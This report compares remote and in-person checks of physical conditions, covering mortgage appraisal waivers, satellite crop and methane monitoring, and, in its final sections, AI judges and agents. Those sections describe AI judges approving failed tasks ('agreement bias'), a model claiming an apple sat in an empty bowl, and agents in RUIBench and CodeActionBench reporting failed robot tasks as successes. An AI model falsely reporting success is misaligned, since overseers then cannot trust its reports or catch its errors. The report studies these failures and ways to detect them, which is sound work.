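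Both authors work for Freddie Mac, but the bigger problem is that ACE determines which loans get waivers. The comparison group includes loans that ACE didn't approve for a waiver, perhaps because it had too little data or its estimate didn't support the price. Those loans might have become delinquent more often whether or not an appraiser visited. Bosshardt, Doerner and Xu (2022), in *Mortgage Appraisal Waivers and Prepayment Speeds*, also found that waivers go disproportionately to refinances and less risky borrowers. A loan that the borrower pays off early by refinancing again can't become delinquent later, and Karamon and McManus acknowledge that this gives waived loans an advantage.

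The researchers tried to correct for selection with a method that relied on whether Freddie Mac's model had a forecast for the property. The correction shrank the estimated benefit of a waiver by 63%, or by 57% without the payment-relief cases. That would leave reductions in delinquency of roughly 3% and 6%, compared with the 8.9% and 13.9% listed among the key findings. The corrected estimates were too imprecise to distinguish from zero or from the original results. The paper gives this caveat in a footnote.

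The study is still decent evidence that, under its own selection rules, Freddie Mac can waive many appraisals without a large increase in delinquency. It doesn't show that skipping a visit makes a loan safer.

### Why a leaking roof rarely causes a default

Loan performance is a reasonable test for a company that guarantees loans, but it is a weak test of a home's condition because most people with leaking roofs keep paying their mortgages. Borrowers usually fall behind because they lose income or have other debts. Karamon and McManus excluded payment-relief cases because those had more to do with household cash flow than with the home. The same is largely true when someone misses payments after losing their job in an ordinary year.

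Equity also protects the lender. The average loan with a waived appraisal was about $287,000, and the average loan was 64.2% of the home's value. A home matching both averages would be worth about $448,000, so its owner would have roughly $160,000 in equity. If the roof needs $20,000 of work, the owner has a serious problem but can still sell the house and repay the loan. Rising house prices add to that protection.

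Even a study this large could easily fail to detect the effect of leaking roofs that went unrepaired because appraisal visits were waived. Suppose that 5% of homes have a leaking roof, that a leak raises the owner's risk of delinquency by a tenth, and that an appraiser would have got every leak repaired. Skipping all the visits would then raise the overall delinquency rate by a relative 0.5%, from 0.550% to about 0.553%. The standard error of the estimated waiver effect was about 0.6%, which is larger than that increase. So appraisers could in principle have caught 160,000 leaking roofs among the waived homes without producing a detectable difference.

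The same objection applies to another finding by Calem and colleagues, that automated valuations predict default somewhat better than appraisals do. This is good evidence about prices but no evidence about whether anyone inspected parts of the home such as the attic.

### One person looks, another judges

Hybrid appraisals provide more direct evidence about defects. According to Freddie Mac's *Property Data Collection*, appraisers using a collector's report were "about 2 times more likely" than traditional appraisers to correctly identify problems under Freddie Mac's condition or quality requirements. If this result is right, appraisers who relied on someone else's report identified these problems more reliably than appraisers who visited the home themselves.

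The collector uses a mobile app and a standard set of questions to record the inside and outside of the home, measure it, draw a floor plan and take a required set of photographs, but gives no opinion of the home's value. Collectors must complete training and undergo background checks, and independence rules much like those for appraisers protect them from pressure. Freddie Mac attributes the better results to the report's structure, which captures more information and specific photographs.

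The Appraisal Institute, a professional association of appraisers, replied in March 2025 that Freddie Mac had not released the full study. Without the method, sample size and criteria, outsiders could not evaluate the claim. The association also argued that data collectors have less training and accountability than appraisers, and that photographs may not fully capture a home's condition. Its members lose work when hybrid appraisals spread, but its complaint about the missing study is fair. Freddie Mac (2026) repeated the result more than a year later in an account of how it tests new methods, again without giving the sample size.

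"Two times" could mean an improvement from 5% to 10% or from 45% to 90%. The result also depends on how Freddie Mac decided which homes had a problem. If its staff judged from the photographs, hybrids could have done better partly because they came with more photographs. In that case, a defect that neither the collector nor the appraiser recorded would not have counted against either method. The published result also doesn't include a false alarm rate, which matters because a method that flags more homes will usually catch more defects.

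Dividing the work also creates a gap in responsibility. The hybrid appraiser certifies that they did not inspect the home. They must check whether the data is reliable, but they don't guarantee that it is accurate. The lender is responsible for the accuracy of the collector's report. If a collector doesn't photograph a stained ceiling, the appraiser may have no way of knowing about it.

Freddie Mac's rules allow for this. According to a summary by the lender Pennymac, an appraiser must inspect the home in person if the collector's report lacks enough information about the inside or outside, or if the appraiser can't reconcile significant discrepancies between sources. These are sensible reasons, but they depend on the appraiser noticing that something is missing or inconsistent, so a report that is wrong but complete and consistent would not trigger a visit.

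### Waivers in 2026

Waivers are now routine for refinancing and less common for purchases. The Appraisal Institute's *Appraisals in 2026* (2026) gives these shares for February 2026, from data compiled by the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank:

| Loans with a waiver | Freddie Mac | Fannie Mae |
|---|---|---|
| Purchase | 19.9% | 11.4% |
| Refinance, taking cash out | 27.3% | 20.5% |
| Refinance, no cash out | 47.6% | 47.4% |

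Another 2% to 6% of loans, depending on the company and loan type, used a waiver with property data. The Appraisal Institute (2025) reported that waivers' share of purchase loans in September 2025 was 16.5% at Freddie Mac and 11.9% at Fannie Mae, so the recent growth in purchase waivers has been at Freddie Mac.

In July 2026 Fannie Mae announced that its appraisal alternatives had saved borrowers $3 billion since 2018. According to National Mortgage Professional's *Fannie Mae Purchase Volume Jumps 33% In Second Quarter* (2026), the company calculated this figure by multiplying 5.34 million loans by an average saving of about $550.

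The Appraisal Institute's *Putting Fannie Mae’s $3 Billion Appraisal Savings Estimate in Context* (2026) objects that the estimate counts the fees borrowers avoided, not their net savings. Some of those loans required a collector, who also charges a fee, and Fannie Mae doesn't disclose how many did or whether it deducted those fees. The difference is probably modest. Freddie Mac puts the average price of a collector's report at $200, so even if a fifth of the loans needed one and Fannie Mae deducted nothing, the total would fall by about $214 million, or 7%.

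The association has a stronger argument when it says that savings on low-risk refinances don't justify waivers for riskier purchases. Fannie Mae expanded waiver eligibility in early 2025 for buyers borrowing between 80% and 90% of a home's value. By March 2026, about 9% of those loans had waivers, up from about 2% a year earlier. These borrowers have less equity to absorb an unexpected repair.

The $3 billion also leaves out whatever the appraisers would have found. A $550 appraisal that could avoid a $20,000 loss needs more than a 2.75% chance of revealing an unnoticed defect to pay for itself. Neither side's figures include an estimate of that chance. It may be low, since appraisers mainly estimate value and they miss things, but without an estimate nobody can tell whether borrowers as a group were better off financially.

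### What to copy from the better visits

Home appraisals give little reason to treat one person's visit as the truth, because the reliability of the report depends partly on how that person works. An appraiser who visits a home can still write an unreliable report if they hope for more business from the lender, know the price, and use vague categories. Much of the error comes from conditions like these, which an organization can change without adding visits.

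An inspector who visits a roof to check an AI system's verdict, and already knows that verdict, is in a similar position to the lender's appraiser. They may look harder for damage on a roof the system has flagged, or stop looking sooner on one it has passed. The effect could be smaller than in appraisals, because an inspector usually has less to gain from agreeing. But withholding the verdict until the inspector has filed a report takes almost no effort, and it makes any agreement much more informative.

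A fixed list of questions and photographs should reduce the disagreements between visitors, and it leaves a record that someone else can check. It can also narrow what visitors look for. A visitor who photographs every required room may overlook an odd smell that isn't on the list, so the form needs a space for anything unexpected.

Having one person inspect the house and another estimate its value helps only if the person estimating the value is also independent. In a hybrid appraisal, an appraiser who knows the contract price can still choose comparable sales that support it, however carefully someone else measured the bedrooms. Hybrid appraisals also don't show that in-person visits are unnecessary, because someone still goes to the house.

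### A study that would settle it

None of these studies separates the effect of being there from the effects of independence, a checklist and knowing the expected answer. An experiment could do this by choosing homes at random and sending several visitors to each one separately. Only some visitors would know what an AI system had concluded about the home, and some would have a detailed checklist while others used an ordinary form. Remote reviewers would judge the same homes from photographs, with the same variations. Finally, an engineer who had seen none of the answers would examine each home thoroughly, with a moisture meter and permission to open up parts of the building.

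The researchers would then count misses and false alarms for particular defects, such as leaking roofs and cracked foundations. Sending two visitors with identical instructions to some of the homes would show how much visitors disagree by chance. If a tenth of homes have a serious defect, the researchers would need about 800 homes per method, about 80 of them defective, to distinguish a method that misses 20% of serious defects from one that misses 40%. Using the same homes for every method would reduce the total.

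Freddie Mac could do a simpler version on its own. It could randomly select 1,000 homes it has already offered a waiver for, and pay for a traditional appraisal, a collector's report and an engineer's inspection of each. The appraisals would cost about $600,000 and the collectors' reports about $200,000, plus the engineers' fees. The results would apply to all the homes offered waivers in that period, including those whose owners never miss a payment.

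## How well satellite measurements match the ground

Satellites can measure every farm in a country within days, which no team of visitors could do. Scientists have spent decades comparing satellite measurements with the ground, so the size of the errors is often better known than it is for home appraisals. The dispute is about whether good results in one place will hold in another. A satellite that measures gas leaks accurately in Arizona may do worse in Nigeria, and a model that recognizes wheat in Kansas may not recognize it in Spain.

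### Checking a map against the ground

Suppose a machine-learning model has labelled every field in a region with a crop, and the government wants to check the map. This check, called *ground-truthing*, starts with choosing fields to visit. A random sample works best, usually with extra visits to fields that the map labels as a rare crop. Surveyors who pick fields near the road save time, but those fields may be bigger or better tended than the rest.

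Surveyors have to measure the same thing as the satellite, at about the same time. If they arrive a month after the harvest, they may find only stubble. They also need an accurate field boundary, because a pixel at the edge mixes the crop with the hedge or the neighbor's land.

Next they compare the two sets of labels, crop by crop, because a map can have high overall accuracy and still be unreliable for a rare crop. For example, a region might have 100,000 hectares of farmland, of which 1,000 are sunflowers. If the map correctly labels 90% of the sunflowers but also labels 2% of everything else as sunflowers, its overall accuracy is about 98%. But it shows 2,880 hectares of sunflowers, nearly three times the real area, and more than two-thirds of that land is planted with other crops.

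The last step is to correct the map's total area for each crop, using the same formula that corrected the total for the roofs. The surveyors still won't know which unvisited fields are mislabeled. Fixing those labels takes a better model, and training one usually takes far more visits than measuring the old model's error.

### From 5% of farmers to every parcel

The European Union pays farmers largely according to how much land they farm and what they do with it. National paying agencies used to check about 5% of farmers a year, by visiting them or by having staff examine images of their land. Since May 2018 the agencies have been allowed to monitor every parcel instead. The European Court of Auditors explained in 2020 that in these *checks by monitoring*, software analyses data from the EU's Sentinel satellites to identify crops and activities on the land. Officials then deal mainly with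 the cases the software leaves in doubt.

Under the old system, a farmer could expect a check about once in 20 years on average. Monitoring covers every farmer every season. Repeated images can also show when a farmer mowed a meadow, while someone visiting in August could only guess the date.

The software marks a parcel green if the farmer seems to have met the conditions, red if not, and yellow if the images are inconclusive. For a yellow parcel, the agency can ask the farmer for a *geotagged* photograph, which records where and when the farmer took it. If that doesn't settle the matter, an official can visit. This is a sensible way to use a small number of inspectors, but like the site checks on American railways, it can't reveal misses, which here are green parcels that should have been red.

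EU countries must also assess the quality of their monitoring every year, using a sample of parcels. The sample can reveal misses if it includes green parcels and the assessors use better evidence than the original satellite images, but it may not measure the miss rate precisely. If 1% of green parcels were wrongly marked green and assessors checked 450 green parcels, they would expect to find four or five misses. That count would be consistent with a true rate anywhere from about 0.3% to 2.5%, or roughly 2,700 to 22,500 undetected breaches in a country with 900,000 green parcels.

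The auditors' 2020 report mainly covered how widely governments had adopted the technology, not how often it was wrong. The auditors found good progress in using satellites to check area-based payments, but slower progress on environmental and climate rules. Some of those rules can't be monitored with Sentinel data alone, according to EU Reporter. For example, an image can show that a field is green in winter, but not which pesticide the farmer sprayed on it. The auditors still recommended that the European Commission promote monitoring as a key control system and work on the obstacles.

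The European Court of Auditors favors satellites for checking fields but still sends auditors to inspect paperwork in person. In its activity report for 2025, it counted 4,368 days in the field and called on-the-spot checks "essential", partly because they let auditors examine original records. That figure covers all kinds of EU spending, so it is weak evidence of how accurate satellites are.

### Releasing gas on purpose

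Unlike farm inspectors, researchers who test methane satellites can create the condition they want to measure. Methane is an invisible greenhouse gas that leaks from oil and gas sites and other sources, and it absorbs infrared light that some satellites can record. The researchers release a metered amount of methane as a satellite passes overhead. Analysts who haven't been told whether gas was released, or how much, then report whether there was a leak and how big it was.

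*Single-blind validation of space-based point-source detection* (2023) reports the first such blind test of satellites. Five teams identified 71% of the emissions, and three-quarters of their size estimates were within 50% of the metered rate.

*Unlocking credible space-based methane sensing through a year-long single-blind test* describes a much longer test, which ran throughout 2025 near Casa Grande, Arizona, and covered 12 satellite systems and 15 teams of analysts. Researchers from Stanford and the University of Michigan typically released gas for 8 to 12 minutes around an overpass, but released none about a third of the time. After each quarter, the teams had 30 days to submit their answers.

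The researchers also checked the flow meters they used as ground truth. For the smaller meters, they put gas cylinders on a scale and compared the weight lost with the readings. The largest meter handled too much gas for this, so they compared a year of readings with their gas purchases. After allowing for leaks, heaters and gas left in the trailers, they could account for 98.5% to 100% of the 50,053 kilograms they had bought.

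The results varied enormously between satellites, and between teams using the same satellite:

| Satellite | Analysts | Releases found | False alarms in scenes with no release |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tanager-1 | Carbon Mapper | 31 of 31 | 0 of 5 |
| GHGSat | GHGSat | 47 of 51 | 1 of 9 |
| GHOSt | Orbital Sidekick | 18 of 29 | 2 of 31 |
| Sentinel-2 | Orbio Earth | 38 of 50 | 23 of 42 |
| Sentinel-2 | Momentick | 37 of 69 | 12 of 63 |
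| Sentinel-2 | IMEO | 1 of 63 | 0 of 59 |

Tanager-1 and GHGSat were built to detect methane, and they missed very little. idw's *Spezielle Sensoren erfassen Methanwolken bei klarem Wetter nahezu lückenlos* (2026), a German press release on the test, says that special sensors detect methane clouds almost without gaps in clear weather, which fairly describes these two satellites. There is much less evidence about their false alarms. Tanager-1's analysts raised none in five empty scenes, but they would have had about a 5% chance of that result even if their false alarm rate were 45%.

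Sentinel-2 is a general-purpose satellite whose images are free. Orbio Earth, a German company, used them to find three-quarters of the releases but also reported gas in more than half of the scenes that had none. The United Nations' International Methane Emissions Observatory (IMEO) raised no false alarms but missed 62 of 63 releases. A remote reviewer would therefore learn almost nothing about leaks of this size from a report of "no leak found" based on IMEO's analysis of Sentinel-2 images.

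False alarms also matter more in ordinary use than in the test, because most sites aren't leaking heavily at any given moment. Suppose 1% of 10,000 scenes contain a leak. At Orbio Earth's test rates, 76 of the 100 leaks would produce a correct alert, and the 9,900 scenes without leaks would produce about 5,400 false ones. No one would send inspectors out when so many alerts were false, so an operator would have to raise the alert threshold and miss more leaks.

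### Did the AI systems do worse?

The teams' methods ranged from people tracing plumes by hand to learned models that did most of the analysis. In the study, AI-based methods raised false alarms in 19% of empty scenes (58 of 302), compared with 4% (13 of 317) for other methods. The difference was statistically significant for Sentinel-2 and Landsat, both general-purpose systems, but not for the other satellites.

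Two companies produced 57 of the study's 58 false alarms, so the poor result may not hold for AI detection in general. Orbio Earth was responsible for 34 and Momentick, an Israeli company, for 23. IMEO also uses AI to detect plumes, but its analysts review the results, and it had no false alarms in 102 empty scenes. The statistical test treated all the verdicts as independent, although the same few teams produced them and often judged the same scenes. The true uncertainty is therefore probably larger than the study's interval of 10 to 20 percentage points.

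The teams with many false alarms also found many more leaks. *Balanced accuracy* accounts for both by averaging the share of releases found and the share of empty scenes correctly identified as empty. Geolabe (0.77), Momentick (0.67) and Orbio Earth (0.61) had the three best scores on Sentinel-2, and all three used learned models. The two teams without AI that analyzed Sentinel-2 all year scored 0.59 and 0.50, and random guessing would average 0.50. So the learned models were better at extracting a faint signal from a satellite that wasn't designed for it, but some of their operators reported leaks too readily.

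Results for a newer machine-learning model are encouraging but few. *Global monitoring of methane point sources using deep learning* describes a model that analyzes images from a NASA instrument on the International Space Station. The model found five of the seven methane releases that the instrument recorded, and a sixth appeared faintly in its output, below the detection threshold. It raised no false alarms at the release site on other overpasses.

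### The size of a leak

Detecting a leak is easier than measuring it. The researchers plotted each team's estimates against the metered rates and fitted a straight line to them. For a leak of 1,000 kilograms an hour, the line for GHGSat gives an average estimate of about 870. For the German satellite EnMAP, the average is about 650 when Nanjing University analyzed the images and 1,290 when the French company Kayrros did. Two careful teams using the same satellite could differ by a factor of two.

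A line like this can correct later readings. For GHGSat it works out as:

*corrected rate = (reported rate − 38.5) / 0.83*

The correction raises a reading of 868 to about 1,000. The researchers included false alarms when they fitted the lines, because anyone correcting a reading from a real site can't know whether it is a false alarm. In their simulations, leaving out the false alarms made the corrected total too high.

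The correction removes a team's average bias but leaves the scatter of individual readings. It also works poorly near the limit of what a satellite can detect, where an analyst notices a small leak only when random noise makes it look bigger. Estimates for the leaks that are detected therefore tend to be too high. Orbio Earth's estimates from Sentinel-2 had no detectable relation to the true rates.

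Wind is another large source of error. A satellite measures how much methane is in the air, and analysts need the wind speed to work out how fast it is escaping. Several teams take the wind speed 10 metres above the ground, *U*, from a weather model and convert it to an *effective* speed of 0.34 × *U* + 0.44. If the model gives 4 metres a second when the real wind is 3, the estimated leak rate will be about 23% too high. In Arizona, the wind speeds that teams used agreed only weakly to moderately with measurements taken at the site. A cheap wind gauge on the ground might therefore improve some estimates more than a better satellite would.

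### Cloud and small leaks

The Arizona test was easy in some important ways. The analysts knew where to look, the ground was bright and uniform, and the weather was mostly clear. One team, from the Dutch space research institute SRON, noted faint plumes that it would not have confidently reported at an unknown site. According to the study, its corrections may not apply in cloudy regions or complex terrain.

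Cloud ruled out 42 of GHGSat's 107 possible observations even in the desert. *Controlled release testing of commercially available methane emission measurement technologies* (McManemin, Juéry and colleagues, 2026) describes a 2024 blind test in southwestern France in which GHGSat discarded 11 of its 12 measurements because of cloud or rain. It correctly detected the one remaining release, which gives it a perfect detection score despite the 11 lost measurements. A record should therefore distinguish "no leak detected" from "no usable image".

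Satellites also miss small leaks. By February 2026, Carbon Mapper had published 762 measured plumes of up to 1,500 kilograms an hour from the Permian Basin, an oil and gas region in Texas and New Mexico. Small leaks should be more common than large ones, but the number of plumes drops off below about 200 to 400 kilograms an hour, which suggests Tanager-1 misses many smaller ones. By contrast, the drones and ground sensors in the French test all detected leaks of less than 1 kilogram an hour.

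Measuring a leak's size was hard even up close. Every team in France was off by more than 10% on at least four-fifths of its estimates. Three of the companies later blamed faulty or badly placed wind sensors for estimates that were too low. A drone visit is a very good way to find small leaks, but an inspector's estimate of a leak's size may be no more accurate than a good satellite's.

### When the satellite beats the sample

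In the methane tests, the flow meter was much more accurate than the satellites. Satellite estimates of crop yields are harder to check, because most ways of measuring yields on the ground are poor. *Eyes in the Sky, Boots on the Ground* (Lobell, Azzari and colleagues, 2019) compared satellite estimates of maize yields in Uganda with three ground measurements: farmers' reports, sample cuts and full harvests.

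For a sample cut, a field team harvests and weighs the maize in a small part of a plot, here a square of 8 by 8 metres. For a full harvest, the team does this for the whole plot, which is far more accurate but takes far more work. According to the World Bank, the teams fully harvested 211 randomly chosen plots. For the other 252, they asked the farmers how much they had produced and divided that amount by the plot's area, measured with GPS.

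The farmers' reports were almost useless for measuring individual plots, explaining less than 1% of the variation in measured yields in the working-paper version of Lobell, Azzari and colleagues (2018). Sample cuts explained about a quarter of the variation in full harvests, and satellite estimates explained about half on plots larger than 0.1 hectares where maize was the only crop.

A sample cut can be wrong for the plot even when it is accurate for the square that was cut. The square covers 64 square metres, about 6% of a 0.1-hectare plot, and maize on a small farm can be thick in one corner and thin in another. The satellite measures each spot more crudely but covers the whole plot.

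Testing a satellite against sample cuts therefore understates its accuracy. If the errors of the two methods are unrelated, the share of variation they have in common is the product of the shares of true variation that each explains. Sample cuts explain 25% of the true variation, so a satellite that explains 50% of it would explain only about 12.5% of the variation in the sample cuts (0.50 × 0.25 = 0.125). Even a perfect satellite would explain only 25%. A government that had paid only for sample cuts might well reject a satellite that was more accurate than its own field teams.

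Ground data was still useful for getting the average yield right. The researchers tested one set of satellite estimates calibrated with harvests and another based on computer simulations of crop growth. Both explained the differences between single-crop plots about equally well, but the simulation-based estimates were consistently about a ton per hectare too high. So a modest number of accurately measured harvests would correct the average, which thousands of farmers' reports might not do.

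The satellite measurements matched the ground less well on plots where farmers grew other crops among the maize, which is common on small farms. Small plots are also harder to measure, because at a resolution of 10 metres a plot of 0.1 hectares contains only about ten pixels, several of which will overlap the edge.

### Models that have never seen the place

Learned crop models usually get their ground data from a few well-surveyed countries. *Deploying Geospatial Foundation Models in the Real World* (2025) reports that the labels used by WorldCereal, a project to map crops worldwide, are very unevenly spread around the globe. The project therefore tests models on regions and years left out of their training. This is a much harder test than leaving out random fields, because a random field often has a neighbor in the training data with the same soil and weather. *Benchmarking Geospatial Foundation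 Models for Agriculture Applications* (2026) criticizes an established benchmark, GEO-Bench, because its random selection of image tiles makes it impossible to test how models transfer to new regions.

*Foundation models*, which were meant to reduce the problem, have had mixed results so far. Developers train them on large archives of unlabelled satellite images, then adapt them to a task with relatively few labels. *From Foundation Embeddings to Cropland Maps* (2026) cites a comparison in which models using data from one such foundation model, AlphaEarth, predicted American crop yields and farming practices competitively when trained on local data, but transferred poorly to other places.

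The hardest case is applying a finished model to a new country. Kolluru, Shinde and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Transferability and operational reliability of a Prithvi crop classification foundation model*. They used a model from NASA and IBM that its developers had adapted to classify crops with about 5,000 labelled samples, all from the United States. The researchers ran it unchanged on 37 areas in 12 countries. Its average accuracy was 65% in the United States and 40% in Europe.

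The study scored the model against existing crop maps, not site visits, so some of the apparent errors may be errors in the maps. The exact figures are therefore uncertain, but map errors are unlikely to explain a gap of 25 points.

Much of the decline had to do with timing. The model uses three images from different dates to follow a crop as it grows, and the dates that suit Nebraska may miss the growing season elsewhere. When the researchers kept the location fixed and changed only the dates, accuracy fell sharply. Choosing better dates could therefore improve accuracy at no extra cost. Merging the crop types that the model most often confused, which reduced the number of classes from 13 to 10, also raised accuracy by an average of 8.4 points but made the map less detailed.

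The model's stated confidence stayed high after the dates changed, and it confidently mislabelled between 12% and 51% of each affected scene. Anyone who sent inspectors only to fields where the model seemed unsure would have missed these errors. A more laborious method detected the change in all eight comparisons. The researchers ran the model repeatedly with random parts of it switched off and recorded how much its answers varied.

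Kolluru and colleagues cite research suggesting that repairing a model for a new region typically takes about 3,000 labelled samples per class, or 39,000 for a model with 13 classes. Finding out that the model needs repair takes far fewer. If its accuracy is 40%, a random sample of 100 fields would put it between about 30% and 50%, which is enough to show that the map is unreliable.

### When a checked model could do without new visits

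A good score in last year's check is weak evidence that this year's ground visits are unnecessary. A better test would be whether the model's owner can predict its accuracy in places and seasons that nobody has checked yet. The owner would freeze the model, choose, say, 20 regions not used in its training, and publish an expected error rate for each. Surveyors would then visit a random sample of fields in every region and measure them more accurately than the satellite does.

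If about 150 visits to a region found no errors, we could be 95% confident that the error rate there was below 2%. Testing 20 regions this way would take 3,000 visits. The test should probably allow a few errors, because a model that is wrong only 1% of the time would still have about a 78% chance of making at least one error in 150 visits. Allowing errors would increase the number of visits needed.

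The regions should include some where the owner expects the model to fail, such as areas with tiny plots, constant cloud or an unusual growing season. If the model gives a clear warning in those regions and is accurate in the others, the owner has good reason to skip most visits where there is no warning. The methane satellites would need the same kind of test, with blind releases over dark, cloudy and hilly ground as well as desert. The Arizona test repeated its releases in every season but at only one site.

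Even after a model has passed, people should still visit a small random sample of fields each season, because a new crop variety or a failing sensor could introduce errors without triggering a warning. Those visits could stop if another source provided an equally good measurement. For example, if every farmer in a district sold their grain to a mill that weighed it, the mill's records could reveal an error in the district's estimated harvest, though they would not show which fields the model had got wrong.

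## How AI systems misreport physical conditions

A correction like the one for GHGSat works because the satellite's errors come from conditions such as light and wind, and don't depend on who will read the result. An AI system that examines photographs and writes a report can make similar errors, such as mistaking algae for worn shingles. But its report may also change with the wording of the request, and its training may have favored whatever satisfied the people who checked its work. If its errors depend on such things, a good test result under one set of conditions is much weaker evidence of accuracy under another.

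An AI system may misreport a physical condition because it misread the record. It may also have accepted a false statement in its *context*, the material it works from, including its instructions, a contractor's note and its own earlier messages. Or its training may have rewarded reports that looked right to a reviewer, whether or not they were. Any of these can produce the sentence "this roof is undamaged", so a reviewer can't identify the cause from the claim. Visiting a random sample of sites would let reviewers correct the average error whatever its cause. Preventing the errors is harder because the remedy depends on the cause. For example, a sharper photograph helps with misreading but doesn't fix a bad incentive in training.

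### Misreading the record

Some of the best recent data comes from robotics, where researchers have filmed thousands of attempts at simple tasks and recorded how each one ended. They increasingly use a *vision-language model*, which takes images and text as input and responds in text, to judge from the video whether the robot succeeded. *FailBench* (Navasardyan, Danielyan and Davtyan, 2026) tested 13 such models on 2,197 attempts from 14 public collections. The best, Google's Gemini 3 Flash, averaged a balanced accuracy of 0.77, compared with 0.50 for guessing. The study didn't include the strongest models now available, which may do better.

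The judges were good at noticing that a robot had moved the wrong object. They did little better than chance when success depended on whether two things were touching, and none scored above 0.60 on a set of assembly tasks. In a picture of the whole workspace, only a few dozen pixels may show whether a peg is fully in its hole. *Physical AI* (Gao, Gautam and colleagues, 2026) also points out that an image can show an object's shape while leaving its mass, friction or contact with other objects uncertain. A reviewer looking at an image may likewise be unable to tell whether a bolt is tight.

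A simple change raised Gemini's score from 0.773 to 0.797. A model first picked out the region that mattered, and the judge then saw only that region. This corrected 223 wrong verdicts but made 160 correct ones wrong. A majority vote of the best three judges scored only 0.78, against 0.76 for the best one alone, even though any two judges shared just 28% of their combined errors on average. On the assembly tasks, the vote scored 0.55.

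A judge trained for one setting can work very well there. *RoboJev* (Chen, 2026) reports a balanced accuracy of 95.2% on 268 new attempts by one model of robot, at a computing cost of about 19 cents per thousand verdicts. But FailBench also included five judges that their developers had trained to detect robot failures, and all five did worse overall than the general models they were built from. One had a published accuracy of 80.6% on a test set in which 79.7% of attempts were failures. On a balanced set from the same source, it labelled all 30 failures and 28 of the 30 successes as failures. An insurer choosing roof software should therefore ask for separate rates of misses and false alarms, measured on roofs like its own.

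### Stains, scores and regulators

Carrier Management (2026) describes similar software that insurers use to score the condition of roofs from aerial photographs. The scores can influence how an insurer classifies a home, handles a claim or decides whether to inspect. When insurers use the scores to choose which roofs to inspect, they are less likely to find damage the software missed.

Most public information about errors comes from complaints. *Shapiro Administration Urges Insurers to Properly Use Aerial Imagery and Verify Damages* reports that the Pennsylvania Insurance Department looked into complaints and found that the aerial images often showed only discoloration, streaking or other cosmetic problems. A person could misread a stain as easily as a model could, and homeowners who complain seldom know whether a person or a model looked at the image. So the complaints are good evidence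 that misreading happens, but they don't show how often AI systems do it.

Some states have responded with rules about the images insurers use. According to PropertyCasualty360 (2026), Kentucky's bulletin bars insurers from dropping a customer or denying a claim because of a blurry or low-resolution image, or because of streaking alone, and requires a date stamp from the past 12 months. California's Assembly Bill 1559 would set the limit at 180 days unless someone had independently verified the condition, according to the blog Property Insurance Coverage Law. These rules address poor or outdated images, but a model can still misread a clear, recent one.

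Other measures require a second source of evidence or give the owner a chance to object. Pennsylvania reminded insurers that they must confirm roof damage with a physical inspection, according to Insurance Journal's *Insurers Must Physically Inspect to Confirm Damage Cited by Aerial Imagery* (2024). Alabama issued no new regulations but called it best practice to notify owners before starting a nonrenewal, according to Insurance Journal (2025). In Kentucky, an insurer may have to show independent confirmation if the owner complains, and insurers that use AI to interpret images must also consult the state's bulletin on AI. Like complaints, these measures expose false alarms much more than misses.

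The Tennessee Department of Commerce and Insurance's *Use of Aerial Imagery by Insurers* (2026) notes that aerial images can speed up claims and are a safe way to evaluate property. In Insurance Business' *Drones are winning over regulators as claims chases 'fewer touches'* (2026), Henry Maley of Mid-America Catastrophe Services, a claims firm, says sharper images and wider acceptance have made drone inspections standard practice. In Claims Journal's *The Field Inspection Gap* (2026), practitioners Etienne Font and Javier Delgado worry more about the inspections that come before any software analysis. They argue that people in the field increasingly just document damage while others make decisions remotely, and that AI analysis of uneven inspections can look more precise than it is.

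### Going along with the context

An AI system can approve a false claim even when it has a clear record and is capable of reading it. In *Let's Think in Two Steps*, Andrade, Cha and colleagues (2025) asked models to judge whether AI agents (systems that take actions instead of only answering questions) had completed their tasks. Most of the evidence came from about 1,300 attempts at tasks on websites and desktop computers. Depending on the model, the judges recognized 80% to 96% of the successful attempts but only 34% to 78% of the failed ones.

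The researchers call this *agreement bias*. In the first version of their paper, Andrade and colleagues defined it as a tendency to favor information in the model's context. The current version defines it more narrowly, as a tendency to approve an agent's behavior too readily. In one example, an agent had to put the cheapest opaque phone case in a shopping cart. It searched for a case and added one without comparing prices, and the judge congratulated it on finding the cheapest. The judge had the relevant knowledge, since the model mentioned sorting the results by price when asked beforehand how to do such a task.

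That suggested a remedy. In the two-step method, the model first describes what success would involve, having seen little more than the task and the opening screen. Only then does it see the attempt and judge it. Every model that the researchers tested caught more failures this way:

| Judge | Failures caught | Failures caught, two steps | Successes recognized | Successes recognized, two steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
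| GPT-5 | 78% | 87% | 86% | 85% |
| GPT-4.1 | 64% | 78% | 90% | 87% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 55% | 76% | 94% | 88% |
| Gemini 2.5 Lite | 34% | 51% | 96% | 90% |

The judges also rejected slightly more successes, although Andrade and colleagues attribute part of this to scoring scripts that accepted sloppy attempts. Asking the same model several times and taking a majority vote barely helped. On failed web tasks, a typical verdict had only a 48% chance of being correct, so the majority was often wrong too.

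The two-step method is like withholding the contract price from an appraiser. A company could ask a model what evidence would show that a roof is sound, and only then give it the photographs and the contractor's statement that it is. This would be easy to try, but results from shopping websites don't show how well it would work on roofs.

Only a small part of the study involved a robot, a simulated arm that had to fit a hook into a base and then hang a tool on it. A judge watched and could make the arm replan its next movements. Without a judge, the arm completed at least the first step in 68% of attempts and both steps in 24%. With an ordinary judge, those figures were 78% and 16%. With the two-step judge, the arm completed both steps in 32% of attempts. An ordinary judge that approved half-finished work would produce this pattern. But the first version of the paper reports 50 attempts per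 set-up, so the arm completed both steps 12, 8 and 16 times respectively, and differences that small could easily be chance.

FailBench contains more direct examples of the same bias in physical tasks. In one video, a robot drops an apple on its way to a bowl, and the bowl is empty in every later frame. The model reported that the apple was clearly visible in the bowl, where the instructions said it should go. In another case, the model reported success after failing to determine whether a toy was in a drawer or only at its opening. Navasardyan and colleagues conclude that models tend to treat unclear evidence as success. They base this on an informal reading of some errors, mostly by one model, and warn that it isn't a statistical finding. The bias isn't universal, since two of the specialized judges classified almost everything as a failure.

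### Robots that report success

The same problem appears when an AI agent controls a robot and reports on its own work. A false report of success is a kind of miss. Two recent studies compared agents' reports with an independent check that the agents couldn't see:

| Study | Agent | Failed attempts reported as successes |
|---|---|---|
| *RUIBench* | Claude Opus 5.5 in Claude Code | 82.1% |
| *RUIBench* | GPT-6 Astra in Codex | 70.9% |
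| *CodeActionBench* | Claude Opus 5 in the researchers' own software | 34.2% |
| *CodeActionBench* | Claude Opus 5 in Claude Code | 26.8% |
| *CodeActionBench* | GPT-6 Astra in Codex | 15.0% |

*RUIBench* (Bai, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) tested AI models on 30 simulated tasks, such as inserting a graphics card or using a balance to find a fake coin. About a quarter of Claude's reports of success were false, as were a little over a fifth of GPT-6 Astra's.

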